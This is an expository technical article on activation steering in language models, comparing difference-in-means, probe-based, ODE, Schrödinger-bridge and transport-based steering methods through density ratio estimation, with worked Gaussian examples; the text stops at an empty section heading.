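# When contrastive activation datasets can reliably define a steering target

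## Steering vectors, contrast sets and density ratios

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it or changing its prompt. While the model runs, the user edits its activations, the numbers it computes partway through, usually by adding a fixed vector (the steering vector) that pushes the output towards a behaviour such as honesty or refusal. To find the vector, someone collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that show its opposite, runs both through the model and compares the resulting activations. These two collections of activations form the contrast set.

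Several common methods for comparing the two sets of activations amount to estimating a density ratio, which measures how much more likely a point is under one distribution than under another. Density ratios are hard to estimate when the distributions barely overlap, the data have many dimensions, or there are few examples. A contrast set for steering can have all three problems. But a steering vector contains far less information than a density ratio, so estimating one may avoid some of these difficulties.

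### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, a vector of $d$ numbers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

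Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many features a person would recognise, such as sentiment, correspond to directions in activation space. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features roughly fit this description, from a strong version, in which nearly all do, and judges the strong version almost certainly false. Steering needs only the weak version, but the target behaviour must be among the features that fit.

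### Building one steering vector

One of Braun's datasets concerns myopic reward, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. In one prompt, option A is 100 dollars after a week and option B is 10 dollars now, so B matches the behaviour.

Braun makes two copies of the prompt, one ending in the answer "(B" and the other in "(A". The model reads each copy separately, and Braun saves the layer 13 activation at the answer letter. The "(B" copy gives the positive activation and the "(A" copy gives the negative one. The copies differ only in their last token, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what the model represents about money, waiting and the layout of the question. The preference for quick rewards should remain. The unwanted difference between the letters B and A also remains, and the usual remedy is to vary which letter goes with the behaviour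 from question to question.

Braun repeats this for 250 prompts and averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Here $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the two activations for prompt $i$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the positive and negative activations. The two expressions are equal, so pairing has no effect on the vector once the examples are fixed, though it does help in choosing examples that differ in little besides the target behaviour. To steer, Braun replaces the activation $a$ at that layer with $a + \lambda s$ at every step of generation. With $\lambda = 1$ the shift equals the difference between the two averages, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

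Subtracting activations in this way predates the use of large datasets. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. In the standard example, the method subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the model's activations while it processes another prompt. With a vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings", more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions were about weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

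A direction computed from a single pair is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in the multiple-choice format that Braun later adopted. Their method, CAA, adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they tested corrigibility, a willingness to let developers modify the model. The average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and fell to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

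The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength, $\lambda$. For a simplified model of the network, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives that steering multiplies each next-token probability by $e^{\lambda M}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. $M$ is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Before rescaling, a token with $M = 1$ gains a factor of 2.7 at strength 1 and a factor of 20 at strength 3. Real models are more complicated, but Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded open-ended text, and they limited the range they used.

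### The density ratio

Write $p_+(a)$ for the probability density of activation $a$ among positive examples and $p_-(a)$ for its density among negative ones. The density ratio is

$$r(a) = \frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}.$$

Suppose activations had one dimension instead of 4,096. Activations from positive examples follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and those from negative examples follow one with mean −1. Both have standard deviation 1.

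| Activation $a$ | $p_+(a)$ | $p_-(a)$ | Ratio $r(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 403 |

In this case the ratio is exactly $e^{2a}$, so its logarithm is the straight line $2a$. Increasing $a$ makes an activation look more like a positive example at the same rate everywhere, so steering needs only a single fixed direction. For distributions with other shapes, the best direction can depend on where the activation starts.

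In practice we have only samples from the two densities, and estimating each density and then dividing is unreliable where samples are scarce, as in the last row of the table. With 250 negative samples, the expected number beyond $a = 3$ is about 0.01, so any estimate of $p_-$ there is close to guesswork. If the estimate is 0.0003 and the true value is 0.00013, a difference too small to see on a plot, the estimated ratio is 180 instead of 403. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) recommends estimating the ratio directly because dividing by an estimated quantity tends to enlarge the error.

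Direct methods fit the ratio itself. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) traces this approach to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a harder problem on the way to an easier one. The ratio of two complicated densities can be simple, because features common to both cancel. One direct method, described in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021), trains a classifier to tell positive samples from negative ones. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that gives probability $c(a)$ to "positive" implies a ratio of $c(a)/(1-c(a))$. At $a = 1$ the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.88, and 0.88/0.12 matches the 7.4 in the table up to rounding. Other direct methods look for a ratio that, when used to reweight the negative samples, reproduces the mean of the positive ones. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short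 Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, warn that matching finitely many such averages may miss the true ratio even with unlimited data.

Estimating the density ratio directly removes an unnecessary difficulty, but the problem is still hard. *Constructive Setting of the Density Ratio Estimation Problem and its Rigorous Solution* (2013) shows that finding the ratio means solving an ill-posed equation, in which small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer. The data enter on both sides of this equation, so both sides are only approximate. Estimation is harder still when the two distributions are far apart, because samples from one then carry little information about the other. This condition is known as the density chasm (Liu, 2026, *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*).

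If the two bell curves are centered at 5 and −5 and we draw 250 samples from each, every positive sample will almost certainly lie to the right of every negative one. A logistic classifier can then always improve its fit by becoming steeper, so the data put no upper limit on the ratio's slope. Someone who knew in advance that both curves were bells of equal width could still work out the ratio. Even without that knowledge, the same contrast set gives a good estimate of the difference in means, which is 10, to within about 0.09.

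Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* that many existing steering methods implicitly optimise the logarithm of the density ratio. According to the survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), the multi-step method in *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does so explicitly, taking its steering directions from the log ratio.

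### Covariate shift, importance weights and overlap

Statisticians often want density ratios for a different purpose, which is to correct for data collected in the wrong place. Covariate shift means that the inputs $x$ come from one distribution during fitting and another during use, while the relation between an input and its outcome $y$ stays the same. The standard correction, which Kimura and Hino credit to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, gives each fitting example an importance weight

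$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{fit}}(x)}$$

so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. On average, the weighted error on the old data then equals the ordinary error on the new data.

Weighting examples by the density ratio makes the result less stable. If the fitting inputs follow the bell curve centred on −1 and the new inputs follow the one centred on 1, an example at $x = 1$ counts as much as about 55 examples at $x = -1$, so a few chance draws can decide the result.

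Weighting cannot help where the fitting data have zero probability, so the correction requires overlap, meaning that the fitting distribution must put probability wherever the new one does. Theorems often require more than overlap. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), for instance, assumes that the density ratio stays below some fixed number at every input. Even the two bell curves violate that condition, since $e^{2x}$ grows without limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses such cases and notes that much earlier work assumed either a bounded ratio or one known exactly.

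In steering, the input is an activation and the outcome is the model's response to adding a steering vector to it. Covariate shift would mean that the model responds the same way wherever that activation occurs. That isn't guaranteed, because later layers also use the activations of other tokens, so two prompts can produce the same vector at one position and still lead to different outputs.

### Three distributions and two overlaps

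Density ratio estimation involves two distributions, but steering involves three: the positive activations $p_+$, the negative activations $p_-$, and the deployment distribution $q$ of activations to which the steering vector $s$ is added. $q$ need not resemble $p_-$, though it is easy to think of steering as moving non-matching activations to the matching side. Adding $s$ moves an activation to the positive mean only if the activation starts exactly at the negative mean.

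In CAA, $q$ differs from both halves of the contrast set by construction, because the activations are all recorded at an answer letter, whereas steering acts on every token after the prompt. Even Braun's test, which uses held-out questions in the same format, ends the prompt at the open bracket and steers there, one token before the position where the training activations were recorded. Using the vector in an ordinary conversation moves $q$ further from both halves.

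There are two overlaps to check, and either can fail without the other. The positive and negative activations must overlap enough for their ratio to be estimated, and the deployment activations must lie close enough to the contrast set. In the one-dimensional example, curves at 1 and −1 overlap enough, but they don't show what happens at 20. With curves at 5 and −5, the ratio can't be estimated reliably, yet if deployment activations also cluster around −5, the contrast set covers them well. Dalili and colleagues make a related point about methods that compute a new direction for each activation. These methods produce a direction for any input, and the direction alone doesn't show whether the contrast data support using it there.

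### What a reliable target has to do

CAA extracts one fixed direction from a contrast set, while other methods fit a direction that varies with the current activation or try to match a whole population of activations. "Steering target" here refers to any of these. Calling a target reliable involves four separate claims.

A steering target should be reproducible, meaning that a fresh sample of examples should give nearly the same target. For a direction, the natural measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Braun drew random subsets from 500 pairs in each of 36 datasets and compared each subset's vector with the one from all 500. For most datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are somewhat inflated because the 500 pairs include the subset. Comparing two separate halves of the data avoids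 this overlap. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this and reports similarities of at least 0.91, except for the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

The vector should also reflect the intended behaviour, and reproducibility is no evidence that it does. If B were the matching answer to every question, the vector would encode "B rather than A" and still be reproducible. Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations in their format always separate by letter, so they looked for a further separation by behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a subtler confound in a speech model, where roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from the speakers they had in common. "Angry"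 was hardly a distinct target, since two "angry" directions computed from different speakers had a similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise" directions that also came from different speakers.

The target should also hold on deployment inputs. A direction that means "prefers quick rewards" at the answer letter of a quiz might mean something else, or nothing, in the middle of a paragraph about pensions. We can't detect this from new quiz samples, however many we draw.

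Finally, adding the vector should change behaviour as intended. Braun defines the effect size as the change that steering causes in the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the non-matching one. An input is anti-steerable if its effect size is negative, meaning that steering moved the model away from the behaviour. Averages can hide many such inputs. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, although the average effect was positive.

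Density ratio theory applies most directly to the first and third of these claims, and even there it may overstate the difficulty. Braun's 250 pairs are far too few to learn an arbitrary function of 4,096 variables, but perhaps enough to learn a single average. A wide gap between positive and negative activations makes estimates of the ratio unreliable but does not harm the difference in means. Deployment far from the contrast set looks more dangerous, because even a precisely measured direction can be the wrong one there. The open question is which known failures of density ratio estimation also affect steering, and for which kinds of target.

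## Derivations: which steering methods estimate a density ratio

A steering method is subject to the difficulties of density ratio estimation only if it estimates a density ratio. Some methods do, while others compute something simpler, such as a difference in means. That difference would equal the gradient of a log density ratio if the activations followed a particular distribution, but this equivalence doesn't make averaging 250 differences any harder. We therefore need to know both what a method's formula equals and what the method does with the data.

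Let $h(a) = \log r(a)$ be the log of the density ratio. Its gradient $\nabla h(a)$ points in the direction in which $h$ increases fastest, and the gradient's length is the rate of increase in that direction. Under the density-ratio interpretation of steering, a method moves each activation along $\nabla h$, towards places where positive examples are more common relative to negative ones. Zhao and colleagues call $h$ a barrier function, a term from control theory for a function that is positive where a system should stay and negative elsewhere.

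### Gaussian activations

Suppose both sets of activations follow normal distributions with identity covariance, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Apart from a constant that cancels in the ratio, each log density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a-\mu_\pm\rVert^2$, with gradient $-(a-\mu_\pm)$. Subtracting the negative one from the positive one gives

$$\nabla h(a) = -(a-\mu_+) + (a-\mu_-) = \mu_+ - \mu_- = s.$$

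The activation $a$ drops out, so the gradient is the same everywhere, and it equals the vector that CAA adds.

Now let the two distributions share some other covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each log density becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu_\pm)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_\pm)$, and the same subtraction gives

$$\nabla h(a) = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This vector is also constant, but it generally points in a different direction from the difference in means. It is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Braun notes that it matches the difference in means when the covariances are equal and spherical, meaning that activations vary equally in all directions. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two also match whenever $s$ lies along a principal axis of $\Sigma$. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language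 Models* (2026) gives conditions under which they nearly match and extends the comparison to nonlinear features of the activations.

A two-dimensional case shows how far apart they can be. Let both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, with the negative mean at $(0,0)$ and the positive mean at $(1,0)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}s = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

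The difference in means points along $(1,0)$, and the log-ratio gradient points along $(1,-0.8)$, about 39 degrees away. Moving along the gradient lowers the second coordinate, even though its mean is the same in both sets. This makes sense for a classifier, because a high first coordinate could come from the behaviour or from variation that the two coordinates share, and a low second coordinate makes shared variation a less likely explanation.

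The gradient is less obviously a good direction for steering. Suppose we start at the negative mean and move until the first coordinate reaches 1. Moving along the difference in means takes us to $(1,0)$, the centre of the positive distribution, where the density ratio is 4.0. Moving along the gradient takes us to $(1,-0.8)$, where the ratio is 23.7 but the positive density is only 41% of its peak. Positive examples are rarer there than at $(1,0)$, but the ratio is higher because negative examples have become rarer still.

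The direction in which the density ratio rises fastest also depends on how we measure distance. An ordinary gradient uses Euclidean distance. If we measure distance in standard deviations instead, so that a step along a highly variable direction counts as short, the steepest direction becomes $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}s = s$ for any shared covariance $\Sigma$. Under this measure, the difference in means $s$ is therefore the steepest direction even when the covariance is not the identity. Using $s$ also avoids estimating $\Sigma$, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at $d = 4{,}096$.

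With unequal covariances the activation no longer cancels:

$$\nabla h(a) = \left(\Sigma_-^{-1}-\Sigma_+^{-1}\right)a + \Sigma_+^{-1}\mu_+ - \Sigma_-^{-1}\mu_-.$$

The best direction now depends on where the activation starts, and it can point away from the positive mean. In one dimension, put the positive mean at 1 with standard deviation 2 and the negative mean at −1 with standard deviation 1. The gradient of the log density ratio is $(3a+5)/4$, which is negative below $a = -1.67$. About a quarter of negative activations lie there, and the gradient pushes them left because the wide positive distribution has higher density than the narrow negative one far to the left. Moving them left does raise the ratio, but few people collecting a contrast set would intend it.

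### Logistic probes

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) steers a model using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations. As Dalili and colleagues describe it, ITI trains linear probes on the outputs of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens), keeps the heads whose probes classify held-out data best, and adds a vector in the direction of each probe's weights.

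As with any classifier, the probe's odds give the density ratio, after a correction if the two sets differ in size. A logistic probe models the log of the odds as $\theta^\top a$, so with $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples

$$h(a) = \theta^\top a + \log\frac{N_-}{N_+}, \qquad \nabla h(a) = \theta.$$

With three times as many positive as negative examples, the correction is $-\log 3$, or about −1.1. It multiplies the estimated ratio by the same factor everywhere and does not change the direction.

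A linear probe assumes that the log ratio of the two densities is a linear function of the activation, but it doesn't model either density separately. Zhao and colleagues' statement that probes estimate the ratio without strong distributional assumptions is therefore true only of the separate densities. One of the standard density ratio estimators Liu describes is a log-linear model, which sets $r(a)$ proportional to $e^{\alpha^\top\phi(a)}$ for chosen features $\phi$ and rescales it to average 1 over the negative samples. When the feature is the raw activation, the log ratio is again linear, with the constant gradient $\alpha$, so this model belongs to the same family as the probe, though the two are fitted using different criteria.

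Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that with unlimited data and a shared covariance, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}s$. They also point out that when a flat boundary separates the examples perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the examples nearest to it. The resulting classifier is still usable, but its direction may differ from that of the population log ratio.

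The difference in means reappears at the other extreme. Start fitting a logistic probe with $\theta = 0$ and $n$ examples in each set. At that point the probe gives every example a probability of one half, so the gradient of its log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^- = \tfrac{n}{2}\,s.$$

The first step of training is therefore exactly along the difference in means, whatever the distributions. If the penalty is strong enough to keep $\theta$ near zero, the trained probe points almost in that direction. With a weaker penalty, the probe turns towards the fitted log-ratio gradient, so the regularisation strength partly determines which of the two vectors the probe returns.

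### ODESteer: a curved ratio and many steps

A linear probe gives every activation the same push. ODESteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, replaces the raw activation with nonlinear features and fits

$$h(a) = w^\top\phi(a) + b$$

by logistic regression. The features are polynomials of degree 2, so they include products of pairs of coordinates. Writing out every such product for 4,096 coordinates would take about 8.4 million features. ODESteer first scales each activation to length 1 and then uses a random compression with 8,000 features.

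Degree 2 is a natural choice because the log density ratio of two Gaussians with unequal covariances is quadratic. A quadratic model without the compression and rescaling could represent that log ratio exactly. ODESteer approximates it without assuming that either set is Gaussian.

Because the direction now varies, the method moves in small steps and recomputes it each time:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \frac{T}{10}\,\frac{\nabla h(a_k)}{\lVert\nabla h(a_k)\rVert}, \qquad k = 0,\dots,9.$$

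This is Euler's method for solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), hence the name. CAA is the version with one step and a constant direction, so splitting the step into smaller ones would give the same result.

Of the methods covered so far, ODESteer best matches the density-ratio interpretation, because it estimates a log density ratio from samples and steers activations to increase it. Its gains on several benchmarks are evidence that this kind of steering can be useful, but they don't show that the estimated ratio is accurate.

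### COBRAS and its limiting case

COBRAS, from Dalili and colleagues, starts from a different problem, which is to find a random process that carries the negative population of activations to the positive one while staying as close as possible to Brownian motion, or undirected random wandering. The solution is called a Schrödinger bridge. COBRAS works on a sphere, scaling each activation to length 1 and restoring its original length afterwards.

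With finite data, COBRAS computes a plan that pairs negative examples with positive ones. A parameter $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the plan favours nearby pairs. To steer an activation $x$, COBRAS draws an arrow along the sphere from $x$ to each example. It then subtracts a weighted average of the arrows to negative examples from a weighted average of the arrows to positive ones. The weights combine the pairing plan with a bell-shaped kernel $K_b(x,h)$, which gives more weight to examples $h$ near $x$. The bandwidth $b$ controls how quickly this weight falls with distance.

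As $\varepsilon$ grows, distance stops mattering to the plan, and in the limit every negative example pairs equally with every positive one. The plan's contribution to the weights then cancels, leaving only the kernels:

$$v(x) \;\to\; b\,\nabla\log\frac{\hat p_b^{\,+}(x)}{\hat p_b^{\,-}(x)}.$$

Here $\hat p_b^{\,\pm}$ are kernel density estimates, which place a small bump at every example and average the bumps. The gradient is taken along the sphere. In this limit COBRAS follows the log of an estimated density ratio.

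Dalili and colleagues bound the difference between the actual field and the limit by $2\pi\left(e^{\pi^2/(2\varepsilon)}-1\right)$. The bound is 0.32 at $\varepsilon = 100$ and about 870 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Two such fields can never differ by more than $4\pi$, or about 12.6, so the bound is uninformative at $\varepsilon = 1$. It assumes the worst case, in which some examples lie on opposite sides of the sphere, and the difference may be smaller for real data.

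The authors state several limits to this result. It keeps the samples fixed and uses one bandwidth for both sets, whereas the practical method chooses a bandwidth for each set at each activation. It also requires the transport costs to vanish, which removes the part of COBRAS that distinguishes it from a kernel ratio. It does not establish that the practical steering rule is optimal. Finally, it leads to a ratio of two estimates, and reaching the true ratio would also require those estimates and their gradients to converge as the number of samples grows and the bandwidth shrinks. The authors do not prove this for their kernel.

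The solution to the original bridge problem follows the gradient of a log ratio of two Schrödinger potentials, which $p_+$ and $p_-$ determine jointly, so it doesn't directly yield $p_+/p_-$ either. To ensure that this solution exists, Dalili and colleagues assume that both densities are smooth and positive everywhere on the sphere, so the population argument starts with full overlap. COBRAS is therefore related to density ratio estimation, but it is a density ratio estimator only in the limit.

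### A direction without a stopping place

A linear log ratio increases without limit in one direction. For the unit-variance normal distributions centered at 1 and −1, the ratio at $a = 10$ is about 485 million, but the density of positive examples there is only about $10^{-18}$. Repeatedly moving an activation along the gradient will therefore keep increasing the ratio even as the activation moves far from both sets of data.

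The log-ratio gradient doesn't imply that steering should stop at the positive mean. If the covariance is the identity, a step of one gradient from the negative mean ends there, but this depends on the units. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the difference in means 10 times longer and the log-ratio gradient 10 times shorter, so a step of one gradient then covers only a hundredth of the gap.

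A curved log ratio can have a maximum, but it may not be a sensible one. If the positive distribution has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the negative has mean −1 and standard deviation 2 (the reverse of the earlier arrangement), the log ratio's gradient is $(5-3a)/4$. The ratio then peaks at 1.67, beyond the positive mean.

ODESteer discards even this information by scaling every gradient to length 1, so its ten steps always add up to a path of length $T$, whether the slope is steep or almost flat. Zhao and colleagues choose $T$ separately for each model, from 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and from 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. They plot the fitted log ratio along the paths of 100 negative activations, and it keeps rising. In a separate test, they find that text quality can deteriorate when $T$ is too large, so a rising ratio does not guarantee that the model still works well at the new activation.

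COBRAS also normalises its field and sets the step length separately, using a tuned time horizon, the activation's angle to the difference in means, and further factors that weaken steering when the activation already looks positive or the prompt looks unfamiliar. So when Dalili and colleagues fit CAA, ITI and ODESteer into one log-ratio framework, they claim only that the directions match and leave the step length to each method.

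### Steering as transport

The difference in means has another justification that does specify where to stop. Instead of asking where the ratio rises fastest, we can ask for the smallest change that gives the negative activations the same mean as the positive ones. Let $D$ be the displacement that some map applies to a random negative activation. To move the mean correctly, $D$ must average $s$, so

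$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D\rVert^2 = \lVert s\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert D-s\rVert^2 \ge \lVert s\rVert^2.$$

The minimum occurs when every activation moves by exactly $s$. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for affine maps, which are linear maps plus a shift. The proof requires finite means and covariances, but not Gaussian distributions or overlap.

If the two sets are Gaussian with the same covariance, adding $s$ matches more than the mean: it turns one distribution into the other. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, derive this from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. For Gaussians, with cost equal to squared distance, the best map is

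$$T(a) = \mu_+ + A(a-\mu_-),$$

where the matrix $A$ turns the negative covariance into the positive one. When the covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and $T(a) = a+s$. This holds for any shared covariance. In the correlated two-dimensional example, transport calls for the difference in means $(1,0)$, and the log-ratio direction $(1,-0.8)$ would move the whole population to the wrong centre.

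Shifting one distribution onto another doesn't require the two to overlap. Adding 10 to every point in a bell curve centered at −5 gives exactly the bell curve of the same width centered at 5, even when samples give a poor estimate of the ratio between their densities.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) builds a steering method, Linear-AcT, on this idea. For each coordinate separately, Linear-AcT sorts the $n$ negative values and the $n$ positive values, pairs them in order from smallest to largest, and fits a straight line $T(a) = \omega a+\beta$ through the pairs by least squares. If the negative values are −3, −1 and 1 and the positive values are 0, 1 and 2, the line is $T(a) = 0.5a+1.5$. The slope is below 1 because the positive values are less spread out than the negative values.

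Rodríguez and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic sentences produced different standard deviations in Gemma 2-2B, so the slope matters in practice and a constant shift can overshoot. The table lists the move under each rule, using the same line as before. That line is also the transport map from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 to one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| Starting activation | Difference in means | Transport map | Log-ratio gradient |
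|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +2 | +3 | +3.5 |
| −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

In the table, all three give the same result only at the negative mean. An activation at 3 is two standard deviations above the negative mean. Transport leaves it at 3, which is also two standard deviations above the positive mean. The difference in means moves it to 5, which is four standard deviations above the positive mean.

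Linear-AcT replaces $a$ with $(1-\lambda)a+\lambda T(a)$, where the strength $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full transport. For a constant shift, this reduces to CAA's formula, $a+\lambda s$, but the multiplier has a different meaning. In CAA, a multiplier of 3 is just a stronger push, but under the transport interpretation it overshoots the target by $2s$. When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, Linear-AcT also leaves values outside the range of the negative examples unchanged, because the line was fitted without data there.

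Linear-AcT does not correct differences in correlation, because it treats each coordinate separately. Suppose both sets have variance 1 in each coordinate, but the correlation is 0.8 in one set and −0.8 in the other. Each coordinate's distribution can then differ between the sets only in its mean, so Linear-AcT adds a constant shift and the correlation stays wrong. Singh and colleagues avoid this with a second method, MiMiC, which uses the Gaussian transport map above to match the means and the full covariances.

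The difference in means and MiMiC were both tested on GPT-2 large, after being fitted to sentences that people had labelled as toxic or not. The difference in means reduced the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and MiMiC reduced it to 9%. Perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the difference in means and to 30.7 with MiMiC. On a dialect-bias task, matching the covariance as well, as MiMiC does, brought no clear further benefit. A closer match between the distributions therefore sometimes helps, but it makes the text somewhat less fluent.

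Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, which they suggest is one reason neither method reached the best existing results on toxicity. Transport removes the need for the positive and negative sets to overlap, but it still assumes that its input activations come from the negative set. A perfect map from $p_-$ to $p_+$ produces a distribution other than $p_+$ when applied to a different deployment distribution $q$.

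CAA can also fail when each set has several clusters. Suppose half the negative activations sit near 0 and half near 10, while half the positive ones sit near 2 and half near 8. Both means are 5, so the difference in means is zero and CAA does nothing. A transport map would move the negative activations near 0 up by 2 and those near 10 down by 2, and a sufficiently flexible ratio model would also push both groups inwards. Abdullaev and colleagues cluster each set, compute a transport plan between the clusters, and blend the cluster shifts according to how near an activation is to each cluster. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines how much of this method's effect still comes from the ordinary difference in means.

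A steering formula can also be derived without transport or density ratios. *MidSteer* (2026) derives an affine map that switches one concept to another while changing as little as possible outside the subspace that carries the concept, and it distinguishes this goal from matching whole distributions.

### Principal components

Neither reading fits methods based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Representation Engineering (RepE), as Zhao and colleagues implement it, steers along the first principal component of the positive-minus-negative differences within pairs. They group RepE with the methods that tend to raise the log ratio, but give no derivation for it like those for CAA and ITI.

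Suppose half the differences are $(1,5)$ and half are $(1,-5)$. Their mean is $(1,0)$, since they all have the same first coordinate and their second coordinates cancel. The direction of greatest variation is $(0,1)$, along which the two halves have opposite signs. Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean, which here removes the vector that CAA would keep.

In the correlated Gaussian example, if we form pairs at random, the differences vary most along $(1,1)$. This direction is 45 degrees from the difference in means and 84 degrees from the log-ratio gradient. A principal component also has no inherent sign or length. In a separate step, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) aligns the signs of the leading components and rescales their combination to the length of the difference in means.

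Principal component analysis can still find the right direction if the behaviour dominates the variation in the data. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate along the top two components of the pooled activations, using datasets they had built to vary in little besides truth. That success depends on how they chose the examples, because principal component analysis doesn't use the labels and so can't distinguish the intended variation from any other.

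### What an algebraic match can establish

Any fixed vector $v$ is the gradient of some log density ratio. For example, if the positive distribution is a Gaussian centred at $v$ and the negative one is a Gaussian centred at 0, both with identity covariance, the gradient of their log ratio is $v$. Showing that a steering vector equals a log-ratio gradient therefore means little until someone checks that the assumed distributions resemble those of the activations.

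When steering methods do estimate a density ratio, we can tell when two of them should agree from conditions we can measure, such as equal covariances. We can also predict how a method will go wrong when a condition fails. For example, the constant shift overshoots when the spreads differ.

A match between two calculations doesn't make them equally difficult. CAA's two averages have the same sampling error whether or not we interpret the method as estimating a density ratio. Logistic probes and ODESteer fit that ratio to samples, so they are the methods that can be unreliable when the samples barely constrain it. Linear-AcT fits a line to sorted values and doesn't need the ratio.

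The algebra also doesn't show that steering should follow the ratio. Marks and Tegmark tested this with LLaMA-2 models that labelled simple statements as true or false. They shifted the activations at the end of each statement along either a probe direction or the difference in means, and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model treats false statements as it treats true ones). With directions from statements about cities, the logistic probe scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.55 and 0.58. Across all the training sets of true and false statements, the difference in means scored higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the methods classified statements about equally well.

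Part of that advantage may come from the length of the steering vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same score on the vector's own probe as the average true one. For a logistic probe, this makes the steering vector equal to the projection of $s$ onto the probe direction, which is never longer than $s$. At an angle of 39 degrees, it would be 22% shorter. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a better classifier gives a better steering direction. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that a probe tilts away from features that interfere with classification, while the model may represent truth along the untilted direction.

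The formulas also leave out the layers after the one where the activations are recorded. If two models are identical up to layer 13 and different afterwards, a contrast set recorded at layer 13 gives the same activations in both, and hence the same density ratio, transport map and steering vector. But the vector could make one model more honest and the other less honest.

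## Theorems on overlap and covariate shift

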